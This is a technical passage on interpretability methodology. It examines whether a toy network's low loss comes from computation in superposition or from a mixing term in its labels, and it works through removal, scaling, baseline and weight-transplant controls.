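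This procedure finds the same problem in Braun and colleagues' two-layer model, which has the same kind of random embedding and residual connection, with 25 neurons in each layer. Both layers add their results to the residual stream, so the fixed path still contributes $W_E^{\top}W_E\,x$, and the neurons together must again supply $\text{ReLU}(x) + Mx$. The second layer's input also includes the first layer's output, so a plain one-layer network would not be a faithful simplification. The controls would need a two-layer version with the same labels.

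The 2026 model of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim passes the subtraction step. They removed the residual connection, which leaves no fixed path from input to output, so the neurons' target is exactly ReLU($x$). The target is the same in a variant that keeps the random embedding, and they report that training found an identical solution in that variant. A mixing term enters the labels when a fixed path carries the embedded input to the output and the target is defined as if that path copied the input perfectly, so an embedding alone does not produce one.

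Subtraction cannot reveal every unintended advantage. For example, it would miss the lenient loss in Roe and Goldstein's linear model because the labels were clean. A researcher would notice the leniency in the first step only if they had included the loss among the fixed parts.

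## Removing, scaling and replacing the term, then retraining

In the original architecture, the mixing matrix is a by-product of the embedding, so changing one changes the other. In the simplified model, $M$ is a separate part of the labels, so a researcher can set it to anything, retrain the network and see how the loss changes. Bhagat and colleagues set $M$ to zero, varied its size and replaced it with other random matrices.

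The rest of the training stayed the same. Training adjusted only $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$. Each run used 10,000 non-empty batches of 2,048 samples, with a learning rate that started at 0.003 and fell along a cosine curve. Two runs at the same sparsity therefore had the same inputs, on average, and the same amount of training, but different labels.

### Setting the term to zero

Bhagat and colleagues reasoned that if the original network's low loss came from computation in superposition, a network trained on clean labels ($M = 0$) should also beat the naive baseline. With sparse inputs, it did not, so the advantage depends on the mixing term.

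Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later repeated the removal with different settings. They trained ten networks from different random starting points for 100,000 steps, with batches of 8,192 samples and a learning rate that started at 0.01. Each feature was active with probability 0.02. With squared error, the networks again computed half the features and ignored the rest.

They measured this with the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of the error across the 100 features. If half the features have no error and the other half have equal error, the standard deviation equals the mean, so the coefficient is 1. They reported 0.999, and the value differed by at most 0.003 between starting points. Short training or an unlucky starting point therefore cannot explain the result.

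A different result was unlikely, however, because the floor on the clean task is almost equal to the naive baseline. The removal refutes the argument from the low loss, because the low loss disappears when $M$ is removed, but it is a poor test of whether a network shares neurons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim describe removing the mixing as "necessary but not sufficient" for obtaining computation in superposition.

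Setting $M$ to zero also removes all of its effects at once. The matrix might make a lower loss possible, or it might only help the optimiser find a good solution that exists without it. Varying the amount of mixing gives some evidence about which is true.

### Scaling the term

Bhagat and colleagues drew the entries of $M$ from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. They trained a separate network for each value of $\sigma$ they tested, from 0 to 0.08. The loss fell as $\sigma$ increased to about 0.03, then rose again. Their 2025 post describes the initial fall as almost linear.

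A scaling test shows whether the size of an effect changes with the amount of its suspected cause. If training needed only a small disturbance to get started, the loss should drop once and then level off as $\sigma$ increased. A steady fall fits better with a network that gains directly from the mixing, but the mixing could still be helping only through training, since more of it could also help training more.

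Braun and colleagues had unknowingly run a rough version of this experiment, because their choice of embedding width also set $\sigma$. Their width of 1,000 gives $\sigma = 0.032$, close to the best value in the later sweep. A width of 100 gives 0.1, which is above the sweep's range. Their worse results at small widths are consistent with the rising part of the curve.

Bhagat and colleagues call it a coincidence that the original width is so close to the best value. But Braun and colleagues chose that width partly because the network beat the baseline there, which makes the match less surprising. The curve also implies that a much wider embedding would have removed most of the network's advantage. At a width of 10,000, the residual connection's copy of the input would be cleaner, and the network's loss would be closer to the naive baseline.

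### Why the loss first falls in a straight line

The eigenvalue argument from the clean task predicts a curve of this shape. The calculation below, which is not in the papers on the model, assumes that $M$ is symmetric (feature $i$ affects label $j$ exactly as much as feature $j$ affects label $i$) and that inputs are so sparse that two features are almost never active together.

1. As before, the mean squared label along an eigenvector of $M$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, divided by $p$, is $\frac{1}{12}+\frac13\left(\frac12+\lambda\right)^2$.

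2. The eigenvalues of a large symmetric random matrix follow Wigner's semicircle law. For 100 features, they lie between $-2s$ and $2s$, where $s=\sigma\sqrt{100}=10\sigma$. About half of them are negative.

3. The 50 directions with the strongest labels, which the neurons should cover, are those with positive eigenvalues, as long as no eigenvalue is below −1. The condition holds for $\sigma$ up to about 0.05.

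4. The remaining error comes from the 50 directions with negative eigenvalues. Under the semicircle law, $\lambda$ averages $-8s/3\pi$ in these directions, or about $-0.85s$, and $\lambda^2$ averages $s^2$. These directions are half of the total, so the floor on the loss per feature is

$$\frac12\left[\frac1{12}+\frac13\left(\frac14-0.85s+s^2\right)\right]=\frac{1-1.70s+2s^2}{12}.$$

With $\sigma = 0$ this is the familiar 0.083. It falls to 0.071 at $\sigma = 0.01$, 0.062 at 0.02 and 0.055 at 0.032.

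The term $-1.70s$ produces the straight line. Along a direction with a negative eigenvalue, the mixing cancels part of the ReLU's linear half, so ignoring the labels there adds less to the loss. The stronger labels along the other directions do not add to the floor, because the neurons cover them. If something unrelated to the ReLUs were added to the labels, it would contribute only its own square, and the floor would start flat and then rise. The almost linear fall in the published curve is therefore a sign that the mixing interacts with the linear half of the ReLU.

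The term $2s^2$ grows faster than the linear one and eventually turns the curve upwards. The cancellation is complete when $\lambda$ is −½. Beyond that, the linear part grows again with the opposite sign. The floor, which is the best possible loss, is lowest at $\sigma = 0.042$, where it is about 0.053. The formula no longer applies when $\sigma$ is above 0.05, but the same calculation done numerically gives a floor of about 0.067 at $\sigma = 0.08$. A loss that rises at the end of the sweep is not evidence against the mixing term as the cause, because the floor rises there too.

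The trained networks reached their lowest loss earlier, at about 0.03 instead of 0.042. The floor is calculated as if the neurons could produce the best answer within the directions they cover, but ReLU neurons often cannot. When only one feature is active, each neuron responds to either the feature's positive values or its negative values, never both. This limitation matters little for the clean labels, which are zero for negative values. The mixed labels also require a nonzero output for negative values, and that output grows with $\sigma$. This probably explains at least part of why the lowest loss came earlier.

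The match is in the shape of the curve, not its exact height. Bhagat and colleagues say only that the matrices in the sweep are normally distributed, without specifying whether they are symmetric, and the floor is higher for matrices that are not.

### Replacing the term with other matrices

The mixing matrix from an embedding is symmetric and has a zero diagonal, and its entries are not fully independent because they all come from the same 100 directions. Replacing it with matrices that lack some of these properties shows which ones the advantage depends on.

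Bhagat and colleagues compared the embedding's matrix with two substitutes. They drew every entry of the fully random matrix independently, and made the symmetric one by drawing the entries on one side of the diagonal and mirroring them. Both substitutes gave a loss below the naive baseline on sparse inputs and above it on denser ones, as in the original experiment. The symmetric matrix also reproduced the original losses almost exactly. The embedding's own matrix gave a slightly lower loss than either substitute.

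Any matrix of suitable size that mixes the inputs into the labels at random can therefore produce the advantage, even without an embedding or a residual connection.

According to the floor calculation, symmetry helps because only the symmetric part of a matrix can cancel the linear half of the ReLU when the mixing is weak. Any matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, in which opposite entries are equal, and an antisymmetric part, in which they have opposite signs. In a fully random matrix, the two parts are equally large, so the symmetric part has entries of size $\sigma/\sqrt2$, and the floor initially falls only 71% as fast as it does for a symmetric matrix. The floor is about 0.069 at $\sigma = 0.02$ and 0.066 at 0.032, compared with 0.062 and 0.055 for a symmetric matrix.

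This suggests a sharper test with a purely antisymmetric matrix. It would mix the features just as strongly as the others and also have a zero diagonal, but at $\sigma = 0.032$ the lowest possible loss would be about 0.087, slightly above the clean floor. If the advantage disappeared with this matrix, that would show that mixing features produces the advantage only when it weakens the labels in some directions. The test would also address the objection that removing $M$ makes the labels smaller and simpler, because the antisymmetric labels would be as large as the original ones.

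The 2025 post also reports a test of the random matrix's diagonal entries, which add a multiple of each input to its own label. They change the slope of a feature's target without mixing it with other features. With the diagonal set to zero, the random matrix almost matched the embedding's loss on sparse inputs, while the loss on dense inputs rose slightly. So the advantage on sparse inputs comes from the entries that connect different features. The floor calculation predicts the same result, because the diagonal holds only 100 of the 10,000 entries and barely changes the overall spread of the eigenvalues.

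The results on rank were less clear. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it acts, and the mixing matrix from the embedding has the full rank of 100. Bhagat and colleagues found that reducing the rank of $M$ raised the loss in some settings and lowered it in others, but they did not explain why.

The floor allows for both results. Reducing the rank of a symmetric matrix sets some of its eigenvalues to zero, and the effect depends on which ones:

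- Removing all the negative eigenvalues returns the floor to 0.083, because the directions that the neurons leave out are then as strong as on the clean task.
- Removing all the positive eigenvalues leaves the floor where it was, because the neurons cover those directions anyway.
- Removing the positive eigenvalues and then enlarging the matrix to restore its original overall size can lower the floor. At $\sigma = 0.032$, it would fall from 0.055 to about 0.053.

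For a symmetric matrix, the result therefore depends on how much the mixing weakens the labels in the 50 directions that the network leaves out, not on rank by itself.

### Choosing a baseline when the task changes

Setting $M$ to zero removes the suspected cause, but it also gives the network a different function to learn, which is the main weakness of removal as a control. The network trained on clean labels may work differently from the original, and its loss measures success on a different task. The reference line at 0.0833, which Bhagat and colleagues drew for every value of $\sigma$, applies only to clean labels. For very sparse inputs, the mixing adds about $33\sigma^2$ to the naive network's loss per feature, bringing that loss to 0.116 with the original embedding.

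This baseline may be too weak, since nobody adjusted it to the new labels. A fairer version still gives 50 of the features one neuron each but lets each neuron write to all 100 outputs. When one of these features is positive, its neuron can then supply the feature's whole label, including what the mixing adds to the other outputs. The neuron still gives nothing for negative values, and the other 50 features still have no neuron, so the adjustment removes only a quarter of the error caused by the mixing. The loss with the original embedding falls from 0.116 to about 0.108.

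The table gives both baselines and the floor for a symmetric matrix, all calculated for very sparse inputs.

| $\sigma$ | Naive network | Naive network with adjusted outputs | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.01 | 0.087 | 0.086 | 0.071 |
| 0.02 | 0.097 | 0.093 | 0.062 |
| 0.032 | 0.116 | 0.108 | 0.055 |
| 0.05 | 0.166 | 0.145 | 0.054 |

The right comparison depends on the question:

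- *Does a network compute the 100 ReLUs better than separate neurons could?* This calls for a network trained and scored on clean labels, with 0.083 as the baseline. The removal experiment made this comparison and found no advantage.
- *Does the original network do better on its actual task than separate neurons could?* Here its loss of about 0.06 should be set against 0.108. It is about 44% lower, so the network does gain a great deal by sharing neurons, but what it gains on is the mixed function.
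- *Can the mixing term account for a loss as low as 0.06?* The floor with the embedding's matrix is about 0.057, so it can.

The original argument compared a network's score on the mixed labels (0.06) with a baseline's score on the clean labels (0.083). We can't use that comparison to answer any of these questions. It understates how well the network does on the mixed task and doesn't measure how well the network computes the ReLUs.

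The baseline also affects how one reads the scaling curve. The trained networks' advantage over the fixed line at 0.083 is greatest near $\sigma = 0.03$, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also notes, but the largest possible advantage over separate neurons on the same labels keeps growing beyond that point. At $\sigma = 0.032$ the floor is about half of the adjusted baseline, and at 0.05 it is little more than a third. Strong mixing makes the whole task harder, especially for separate neurons, so a researcher who saw only the fixed line might wrongly conclude that it stops being useful to a network with shared neurons.

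Even with the right baselines, retraining cannot show how the original network uses its neurons. That network might compute some ReLUs by sharing neurons and also exploit the mixing. Retraining also cannot show whether a network needs the mixing only during training. Testing that requires running the trained weights on the clean task.

### Seeds, matched training and the choice of σ

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that Bhagat and colleagues' curves come from single runs, without reported seeds or error bars. A seed is a number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and training samples, and in these experiments it can also fix the random draw of $M$. Repeating each condition with several seeds would show how much the loss varies by chance.

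This matters more for some findings than for others. The removal result is reliable, because no network can do much better on the clean task and training in the later study reached the same solution from ten starting points. The overall fall in the scaling curve is too large to be an accident of one run, and its points, which come from separately trained networks, form a smooth pattern. The small difference between the embedding's matrix and the symmetric random one is much less certain. Their floors are in the opposite order, at 0.057 for the embedding and 0.055 for a symmetric matrix of the same size. A fresh draw of a random matrix would change its floor by roughly 0.001, and the variation between training runs is unknown, so single runs cannot establish which of the two allows the lower loss.

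Training every network on the same number of batches makes comparisons between matrices fair at a given sparsity. Comparisons between sparsities are harder to make fair, because a batch of 2,048 samples contains about 2,000 active features when $p$ is 0.01 but only about 20 when $p$ is 0.0001. Counting only non-empty batches does not equalise the number of useful examples. A poor loss at extreme sparsity could therefore mean the network needed more training.

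The choice of $\sigma$ raises a different problem. To compare matrices, Bhagat and colleagues gave the random matrices whatever size led to the lowest loss. In some experiments, they found that size by training a scale factor for $M$ together with the network's weights. Training then changes the labels as well as the network, so the loss can fall because the task has become easier.

Tuning the size is reasonable when testing whether a kind of matrix can produce the advantage at all, because a badly chosen size could hide it. It is less suitable for showing that a substitute reproduces the original result, because it gives the substitute an extra chance to match. Here the best size was close to the embedding's own value of 0.032, and the floor changes by only about 0.001 between $\sigma = 0.032$ and 0.05, so the tuning cannot have affected the match much.

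A stricter design would report two sets of runs, each with several seeds. The first would fix $\sigma$ at 0.032 for every matrix, so that only the structure of the mixing differed. The second would tune $\sigma$ separately for each matrix, then evaluate on fresh draws of $M$ at the chosen $\sigma$, so that a lucky draw would not be mistaken for an effect of the structure.

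## Transplanting the trained weights and fine-tuning them on the clean task

Networks trained from scratch on sparse clean labels never beat the naive baseline. Perhaps no better solution exists, or perhaps one exists but training cannot reach it without the mixing term. Braun and colleagues had suggested something like the second possibility, that the residual connection was necessary for training but was not the source of the low loss. Retraining cannot distinguish between the two possibilities, because every new network starts from random weights and trains only on clean labels.

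*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) showed that starting weights can determine what a network learns. Frankle and Carbin trained networks, deleted the smallest weights in each and reset the rest to their starting values. The reduced networks, which they called winning tickets, learned as well as the full networks or better. To test whether this came from the pattern of surviving connections or from the starting values, they kept the pattern and drew new random starting values, three times for each of five winning tickets.

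In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, with 21% of the weights left, the winning tickets reached their lowest validation loss 2.51 times as fast as the re-initialised networks and were half a percentage point more accurate. The re-initialised networks became less accurate than the full network at about that size, but the winning tickets did not until only 2.9% of the weights remained. Someone who trained only the re-initialised networks would have underestimated what such small networks can learn. The pattern of connections may have helped as well as the starting values, because in two of the convolutional networks in the same study, re-initialised versions kept or even improved their accuracy at moderate levels of pruning.

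The transplant control tests the same possibility with weights that are already trained. If the mixing term only helps training find a good solution to the clean task, weights trained with the term should already be at or near that solution.

### The protocol

1. Train a network on the mixed task and save its weights.
2. Switch to clean labels. In the simplified model this means setting $M$ to zero. In the original architecture, changing the embedding would also change what the neurons read, so it is better to keep the embedding and use $W_E^{\top}W_E\,x + \text{ReLU}(x)$ as the label. The residual path then supplies its share exactly, and only the ReLUs are left for the neurons.
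3. Measure the loss on clean labels before any update.
4. Fine-tune the network, which means continuing to train it from these weights, now on clean labels. Record the loss from the first step.
5. Train other networks on clean labels from random starting weights, with the same number of steps and the same learning rates, and compare the final losses.

The measurement in step 3 needs many batches. At $p = 0.01$, a naive network's loss per feature on a single batch of 2,048 samples has a standard error of about 0.005, so a network whose true loss is 0.083 will often score below 0.08. Averaging over 100 batches reduces the standard error to 0.0005.

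### The result for the compressed computation model

Bhagat and colleagues trained a network on mixed labels and then fine-tuned it on clean ones. According to their 2025 post, the loss "immediately rises to or above the naive loss" at the switch. They wrote that they had "conclusively ruled out" the idea that the network needed the embedding noise only for training. The 2026 paper repeats the claim without the word "conclusively".

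The figure captions are more cautious. The post's caption describes the result as evidence against the hypothesis, and the paper's describes it as a sign that training dynamics are not the only reason for the lower loss. The experiment by itself supports these weaker claims. Working out what the hypothesis predicts at each step helps to establish the stronger claim.

### What a jump in the loss can show

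The training hypothesis has two versions, which predict different losses at the switch. The calculations below, which are not in the papers on the model, use the trained network's loss of about 0.06 on mixed labels and the mixing term's contribution of about 0.033.

If the network had learned to compute the 100 ReLUs and ignored the mixing, its loss on mixed labels would include the full 0.033 from the mixing, so its loss on clean labels would be only about 0.027. Switching to clean labels would then lower the loss. Since the loss rose instead, the network can't have simply ignored the mixing.

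Suppose the network had learned the ReLUs equally well and also supplied the mixing in full. On clean labels the mixing would count as an error and raise the loss to about 0.06 + 0.033 = 0.093. That is above the naive baseline of 0.083, even though the network would compute the ReLUs better than a naive network can. Fine-tuning would only have to remove the mixing to bring the loss back to 0.06.

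The jump would look almost the same if the mixing itself were the source of the advantage. The best possible network for the mixed labels covers the 50 directions in which those labels are strongest. On clean labels, it has the usual error of 0.083 from the directions it leaves out, plus about 0.015 because it still includes the mixing in its output for the directions it covers, for a total loss of about 0.098. A trained network is not quite the best possible one, so its loss would differ somewhat, and any loss near 0.095 fits both explanations.

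The initial jump therefore shows little more than that the transplanted weights do not solve the clean task before fine-tuning. The loss after fine-tuning is more informative. It should fall to about 0.06 under the second version of the training hypothesis and to about 0.083 under the mixing explanation. Bhagat and colleagues report a return to the naive loss, which favours the mixing explanation.

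Even so, fine-tuning can only reach solutions that are accessible by training from one starting point. A better solution might exist elsewhere, just as good solutions existed for Frankle and Carbin's small networks but were hard to reach from new random weights. The lower bound on the clean task rules this out, which failed runs alone could not do, because it holds for every choice of weights. At $p = 0.01$, no network with 50 neurons can have a loss below 0.0830, so neither version of the training hypothesis can be true.

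The bound also means that, whatever the network had learned, its loss on clean labels had to be at or above the naive baseline, apart from a difference of 0.4%, both before and after fine-tuning. The experiment would otherwise be reasonable evidence against the training hypothesis, but the bound already refutes that hypothesis for squared error. The transplant therefore mainly confirms that the training code behaves as it should.

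### The naive loss without the naive solution

The transplanted network can return to the naive loss without becoming naive, because many networks with shared neurons have the same loss and it starts close to some of them. Bhagat and colleagues found that their trained input weights were mostly non-negative, and such weights can reach the naive loss with suitable output weights. Fine-tuning could therefore lower the loss to about 0.083 mainly by adjusting the output weights, with every neuron still used for several features.

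The starting weights may largely determine which of these equally good networks fine-tuning finds. Linda and Phil saw this in networks that compress three, four or five features into two dimensions. They trained each set-up five times with each of four loss functions. With one active feature per sample, squared error was the only loss that produced no clear pattern in the features' directions, and some features ended up pointing in almost the same direction. They warn that random starting weights can sometimes leave "something like" superposition in a network even though the loss does not reward it.

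*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a related result by Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who studied networks wide enough to give every feature its own direction. Random starting weights could still push several features towards the same neuron, and either a penalty favouring sparse activity or added noise could preserve this sharing. Shared neurons in a fine-tuned network may likewise be left over from training on the mixed task.

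A researcher should therefore check both the average error and its spread across features. If the loss is 0.083 but the error's coefficient of variation across features is near zero instead of 1, the network still shares its neurons among features, but sharing them does not lower the loss.

### Reading the possible outcomes

The table applies to transplants in general. It assumes that a researcher has compared the fine-tuned network with networks trained from scratch.

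| Loss on clean labels | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Stays low | The weights already solve the clean task, and the term was needed at most to find them. | Whether the labels are really clean. If the loss is below a proven bound, there is an error in the code or the bound. |
| Jumps, then recovers to below the from-scratch loss | A better clean solution exists and training can reach it from these weights. | Whether training from scratch would reach it too, given more steps. |
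| Jumps, then settles at the from-scratch loss | The low loss depended on the term, and this start gives no lasting advantage. | Whether a better solution exists elsewhere, and whether the network still shares neurons. |
| Starts low and drifts up | The updates are too large, or the loss being plotted is not the one being minimised. | Whether the solution survives with smaller steps or a different loss function. |

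Fine-tuning with small enough steps reduces the loss on average, so an upward drift in that loss is odd. A steady rise in a second score can still be informative. For example, if a network's L4 loss rises while fine-tuning reduces its squared error, training on squared error is moving the network away from a solution better suited to L4 loss.

The loss function can also make a solution easy to reach that training otherwise misses. On clean labels, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim got naive networks with squared error, but every exponent they tried above 2 produced networks that served all the features about equally. Training can therefore find shared-neuron solutions on clean labels without any help from mixing. Fine-tuning those networks with squared error would test whether squared error breaks up shared neurons or merely fails to create them. (Their paper also uses the word "transplant"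 for moving one feature's activations to another feature's neurons, which leaves the weights unchanged.)

### How fast a lost ability returns

In the second row of the table, the network recovers after an initial jump. Interpreting this recovery requires knowing how long the same learning would take without the transplanted weights. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) made this comparison on small language models trained on synthetic tasks to find out whether fine-tuning removes an ability or only hides it.

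In one study, researchers trained models to count how often the letters a, b and c occur in strings generated by a formal grammar, and then fine-tuned them for 10,000 iterations to count only b. In some of the fine-tuning data, each string had exactly one more b than a, so a model could count the a's and add one. After fine-tuning, many of the models could no longer count a's correctly when asked to.

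Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned the models back to counting a's. As a control, they took a model that had learned to count b's in pretraining and fine-tuned it to count a's. It needed 4,500 iterations to reach perfect accuracy, and reached it only with the larger of two learning rates. The models that had once counted a's recovered in 100 to 1,000 iterations if their original training had included plenty of b's, and in about 3,000 if b's had been rare. When the fine-tuning had used a small learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons also improved accuracy on the original task. They concluded that fine-tuning had mostly added a small, local change, which they called a wrapper, on top of the old ability.

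The test was repeated on models that write short stories. These models were fine-tuned to stop writing plot twists, then trained to write them again. One of these models and a control that had never seen twists in pretraining both started with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 iterations, twists appeared in 56% of the first model's stories and 31% of the control's. After 3,000 iterations, the control was slightly ahead, at 81% to 75%. The difference between the two models was clear only early on, so comparing only their final scores would have missed it.

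For the compressed computation model, this makes a jump in loss on clean labels weak evidence that the network has no useful ability. If the network then reached the 0.083 baseline much sooner than a randomly initialised one, that would show that some of its learning carries over to the ReLU task. This would also fit the mixing explanation, because the mixed labels include the ReLUs. Support for the training hypothesis would require a final loss below the baseline.

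### Transferring embeddings between arithmetic models

Later studies have transplanted single parts of a network. Many of them are about grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, starts to get new ones right. A standard task for studying grokking is modular addition, in which the sum wraps around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock.

*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports experiments in which transplanted parts were frozen while the rest of the network trained. An embedding (the table of vectors that represents the input numbers) learned from addition sped up learning of expressions such as 2a + b. For ab + b, the transplant that helped was a Transformer trained on multiplication.

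In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on modular addition until it reached 30% accuracy on new examples, then used its embedding to initialise an eight-layer Transformer for the same task. The Transformer took about 71 seconds to train in total, compared with 393 seconds from scratch, and the small network took only 3 seconds. The Transformer trained from scratch also learned the task eventually, so stopping it too early could have wrongly suggested that the transplant was necessary.

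The method changed both the values in the larger network's embedding and its form. The embedding was the product of two matrices, one copied from the small network and one random. This form restricts what the embedding can represent and might itself have sped up learning, though one ablation gives some evidence against this. Another set of runs kept the form the same and varied only the copied values, using embeddings from eight points in the small network's training between epochs 100 and 2,000. The larger network did better when the small one was already good at the task, and learned with little delay only if the small one had begun to generalise.

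Xu and colleagues also showed that transplanted weights can be useful even if they do not solve the task. In their artificial task, the label depends on two signs hidden among thousands of noise values. A network with three neurons cannot exceed 75% accuracy, because the task has four patterns and needs a neuron for each, but it still learns where the two relevant inputs are. Xu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a wider network given the embedding learned by these three neurons is nearly perfect after a single training step. A network trained from scratch in a similar setting fitted its training data by epoch 5 but began to generalise only around epoch 80. The protocol therefore measures both the score before any update and the recovery during fine-tuning, since a poor initial score can be followed by an almost immediate recovery.

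### Ways to get a false reading

If fine-tuning continues at the very low learning rate where a cosine schedule ends, the weights barely change, so a poor loss will persist even if a better solution is nearby. Returning to the initial rate can push the network away from a good solution before it has time to adapt. Jain and colleagues used a tenth and a hundredth of the average pretraining rate, and in some cases the choice affected whether the model learned the new task at all. Frankle and Carbin saw a similar sensitivity in deeper networks, where they found winning tickets at high learning rates only when they raised the rate gradually at the start of training. The 2026 paper by Bhagat and colleagues gives general training settings but no separate ones for fine-tuning.

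Many optimisers store information from earlier steps, which can add to the jump at the switch whether a researcher clears it or keeps it. Adam, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of the gradient's square. If the researcher clears these averages, the first update moves almost every weight by about the full learning rate, however small its gradient is. If the researcher keeps them and the new gradients are much larger than the old ones, the first update can be about three times the learning rate with Adam's usual settings.

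A sham transplant separates these effects from the effect of changing the labels. The researcher saves the weights and restarts the optimiser and learning rate exactly as in the real transplant, but continues training on the mixed labels, so any jump in this run comes from the restart.

The grokking experiments show that a network can appear stuck for a long time before it improves, so a short fine-tuning run could miss a late improvement. Fine-tuning should run at least as long as the original training, and so should the networks trained from scratch. Otherwise a transplanted network could do better just because it has had more training in total.

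*Acceleration of Grokking in Learning Arithmetic Operations via Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation* (2024) shows how much repeated runs can differ. In one setting, transferring an embedding learned from simple arithmetic to a longer calculation cut the average number of steps before grokking from 42,018 to 10,303. The spread between runs was 13,873 steps without the transfer and 10,661 with it, and the second figure is larger than the corresponding average. Comparing one run with the transfer to one without could have suggested a much larger effect or almost none. Bhagat and colleagues describe their transplant for a single network. Because of the lower bound, their conclusion about the loss doesn't need more seeds, but a single run is weak evidence about which arrangement of neurons fine-tuning produces.

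### Stronger designs

A sudden switch to clean labels might make the network lose a good solution that it could have followed if the labels had changed slowly. To test this, the researcher multiplies $M$ by a number that falls in stages from 1 to 0 and lets the network adapt at each stage. The table gives the lowest possible loss at five stages, calculated for very sparse inputs and the original embedding. The last column gives the clean-label loss of the network that achieves this minimum.

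| Share of the mixing kept | Lowest possible loss on these labels | Same network's loss on clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.057 | 0.098 |
| 0.75 | 0.060 | 0.092 |
| 0.5 | 0.066 | 0.087 |
| 0.25 | 0.073 | 0.084 |
| 0 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

A network that adapted perfectly would gradually lose its advantage on the current labels. Its loss on clean labels would keep improving but never fall below the naive baseline. On a task without a known lower bound, a loss that stayed low until mixing reached zero would be good evidence that the term had only guided the training.

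One option is to transplant only the input weights and keep them fixed. The outputs then depend linearly on the output weights, so ordinary least squares gives the best output weights exactly, and the learning rate, optimiser and number of steps no longer matter. For the compressed computation model, the result on clean labels should be close to 0.083, and the network would still share its neurons.

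Testing the input weights without refitting the output weights would be misleading, because the two adapt to each other. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found this when they replaced a trained network's output weights with a simple formula based on its input weights, which raised the L4 loss by 15%. When they imposed the formula from the start of training, so that the input weights could adapt to it, the loss was only 5% higher than without the formula.

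A researcher can transplant only the output weights, which set the 50 directions of the output space that the network can cover. On clean labels almost any choice of directions is equally good, so this transplant is more useful on mixed labels. If the researcher fixes the output weights of a naive network, which reach only 50 of the outputs, and trains its input weights on mixed labels, the loss cannot fall below about 0.100. With output weights taken from a network trained on mixed labels, the loss should be able to return to about 0.06. A difference of that size would show that much of the advantage depends on the choice of output directions.

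In the reverse transplant, the researcher trains a network on clean labels, then fine-tunes it on mixed ones. This test can be more informative than the original because the lower bound doesn't determine its result in advance. A naive network's loss on mixed labels starts at about 0.116, and the lowest possible is 0.057. If fine-tuning reduces the loss to 0.06, then training on mixed labels leads to a low loss even from the naive solution. If the loss stays near 0.108, the loss of a naive network with adjusted output weights, then the starting point matters on the mixed task as well.

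Fine-tuning directly from the transplanted weights can also delay learning for an uninteresting reason. If an ignored feature's input weights are exactly zero, the feature cannot switch on any neuron by itself, and training can adjust those weights only on the few samples where another feature switches the neuron on. Adding small random values to the zero weights before fine-tuning avoids most of the delay.

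## Building a network by hand from the suspected mechanism

Setting $M$ to zero showed that the compressed computation model needs the mixing term for its low loss, but it didn't show how the neurons use that term. Very different networks could lose their advantage in the same way.

To test whether a proposed mechanism is sufficient to produce the low loss, a researcher can set the weights by hand instead of training them, then measure the loss. If the hand-built network does worse than the trained one, the explanation is missing something. If it does equally well, the mechanism can explain the loss, although the trained network may still work differently. The offset network passed this test on dense inputs, but the sparse solution was harder to rebuild.

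### What the trained weights have in common with M

Each neuron reads from one direction in the space of 100 inputs, given by its input weights, and writes to one direction in the space of outputs. Bhagat and colleagues compared these directions with the eigenvectors of $M$, sorted by eigenvalue. The directions overlapped substantially with the top 50 eigenvectors, which are roughly those with positive eigenvalues, and hardly at all with the rest, whereas a random direction would have about half its squared length in each group.

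They also multiplied each eigenvector by $W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$, which amounts to running the network without its ReLU, and checked whether the direction changed. Only about the first 50 kept their direction, with a sharp drop after that. The singular values of $M$, which measure how strongly it stretches different directions, decline smoothly, so the cut-off reflects the number of neurons.

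The pattern was slightly clearer with the singular vectors of $I+M$. For the embedding's matrix, which is symmetric, both analyses use the same vectors in the same order, so they are not independent evidence. The result for the input weights is more informative than the result for the output weights, which is to be expected because a loss this close to the floor requires writing mostly to the directions where the labels are strongest.

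The entries of $W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$ correlated strongly with those of $M$, but the diagonal entries were higher by a constant. Bhagat and colleagues suggested that the network represents $M$ plus an identity component that accounts for the ReLUs. They could not explain the exact relationship, which changed with the size of the mixing.

A short calculation, not in their papers, gives a candidate. Suppose that $W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$ equals $I+M$ with its 50 weakest directions removed. For a symmetric random $M$, the off-diagonal entries then have a correlation of about 0.9 with those of $M$ at $\sigma = 0.032$, and the slope of the relationship is about

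$$0.5+\frac{0.042}{\sigma}.$$

The slope is 4.7 at $\sigma = 0.01 $ but only 1.8 at 0.032, so it depends on the size of the mixing. Each diagonal entry is the fraction of a feature's ReLU that the neurons deliver to that feature's own output. These entries average about 0.63, which is within the 60% to 70% measured in the trained networks. On clean labels the same calculation gives 50%.

### Why sharing a neuron helps on mixed labels

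An example with two features and one neuron shows where the gain comes from. Each entry of the label includes 0.2 times the other feature, so the input (1, 0) has the label (1, 0.2) and the input (−1, 0) has the label (0, −0.2).

A shared neuron computes ReLU($x_1+x_2$) and sends 0.6 of the result to each output. For the input (1, 0), both outputs are 0.6, and the squared errors add up to 0.32. For (−1, 0), the neuron is off and the squared errors add up to 0.04. The second feature gives the same errors, so the average total over the four single-feature inputs is 0.18.

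A neuron that serves only the first feature can supply that feature's positive label exactly, but it misses the second feature completely. Its average error is 0.28. On clean labels, the best version of each design has an average error of 0.25.

On clean labels, any leak from one feature into another's output is an error, but mixing makes part of that leak correct. If the mixing weight were −0.2, sharing this neuron would increase the error, so a network gains only by grouping features whose entries in $M$ are positive. With 100 features and random entries, no grouping satisfies every pair. The strongest eigenvectors of $I+M$ give the best compromise.

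### Factorising the matrix

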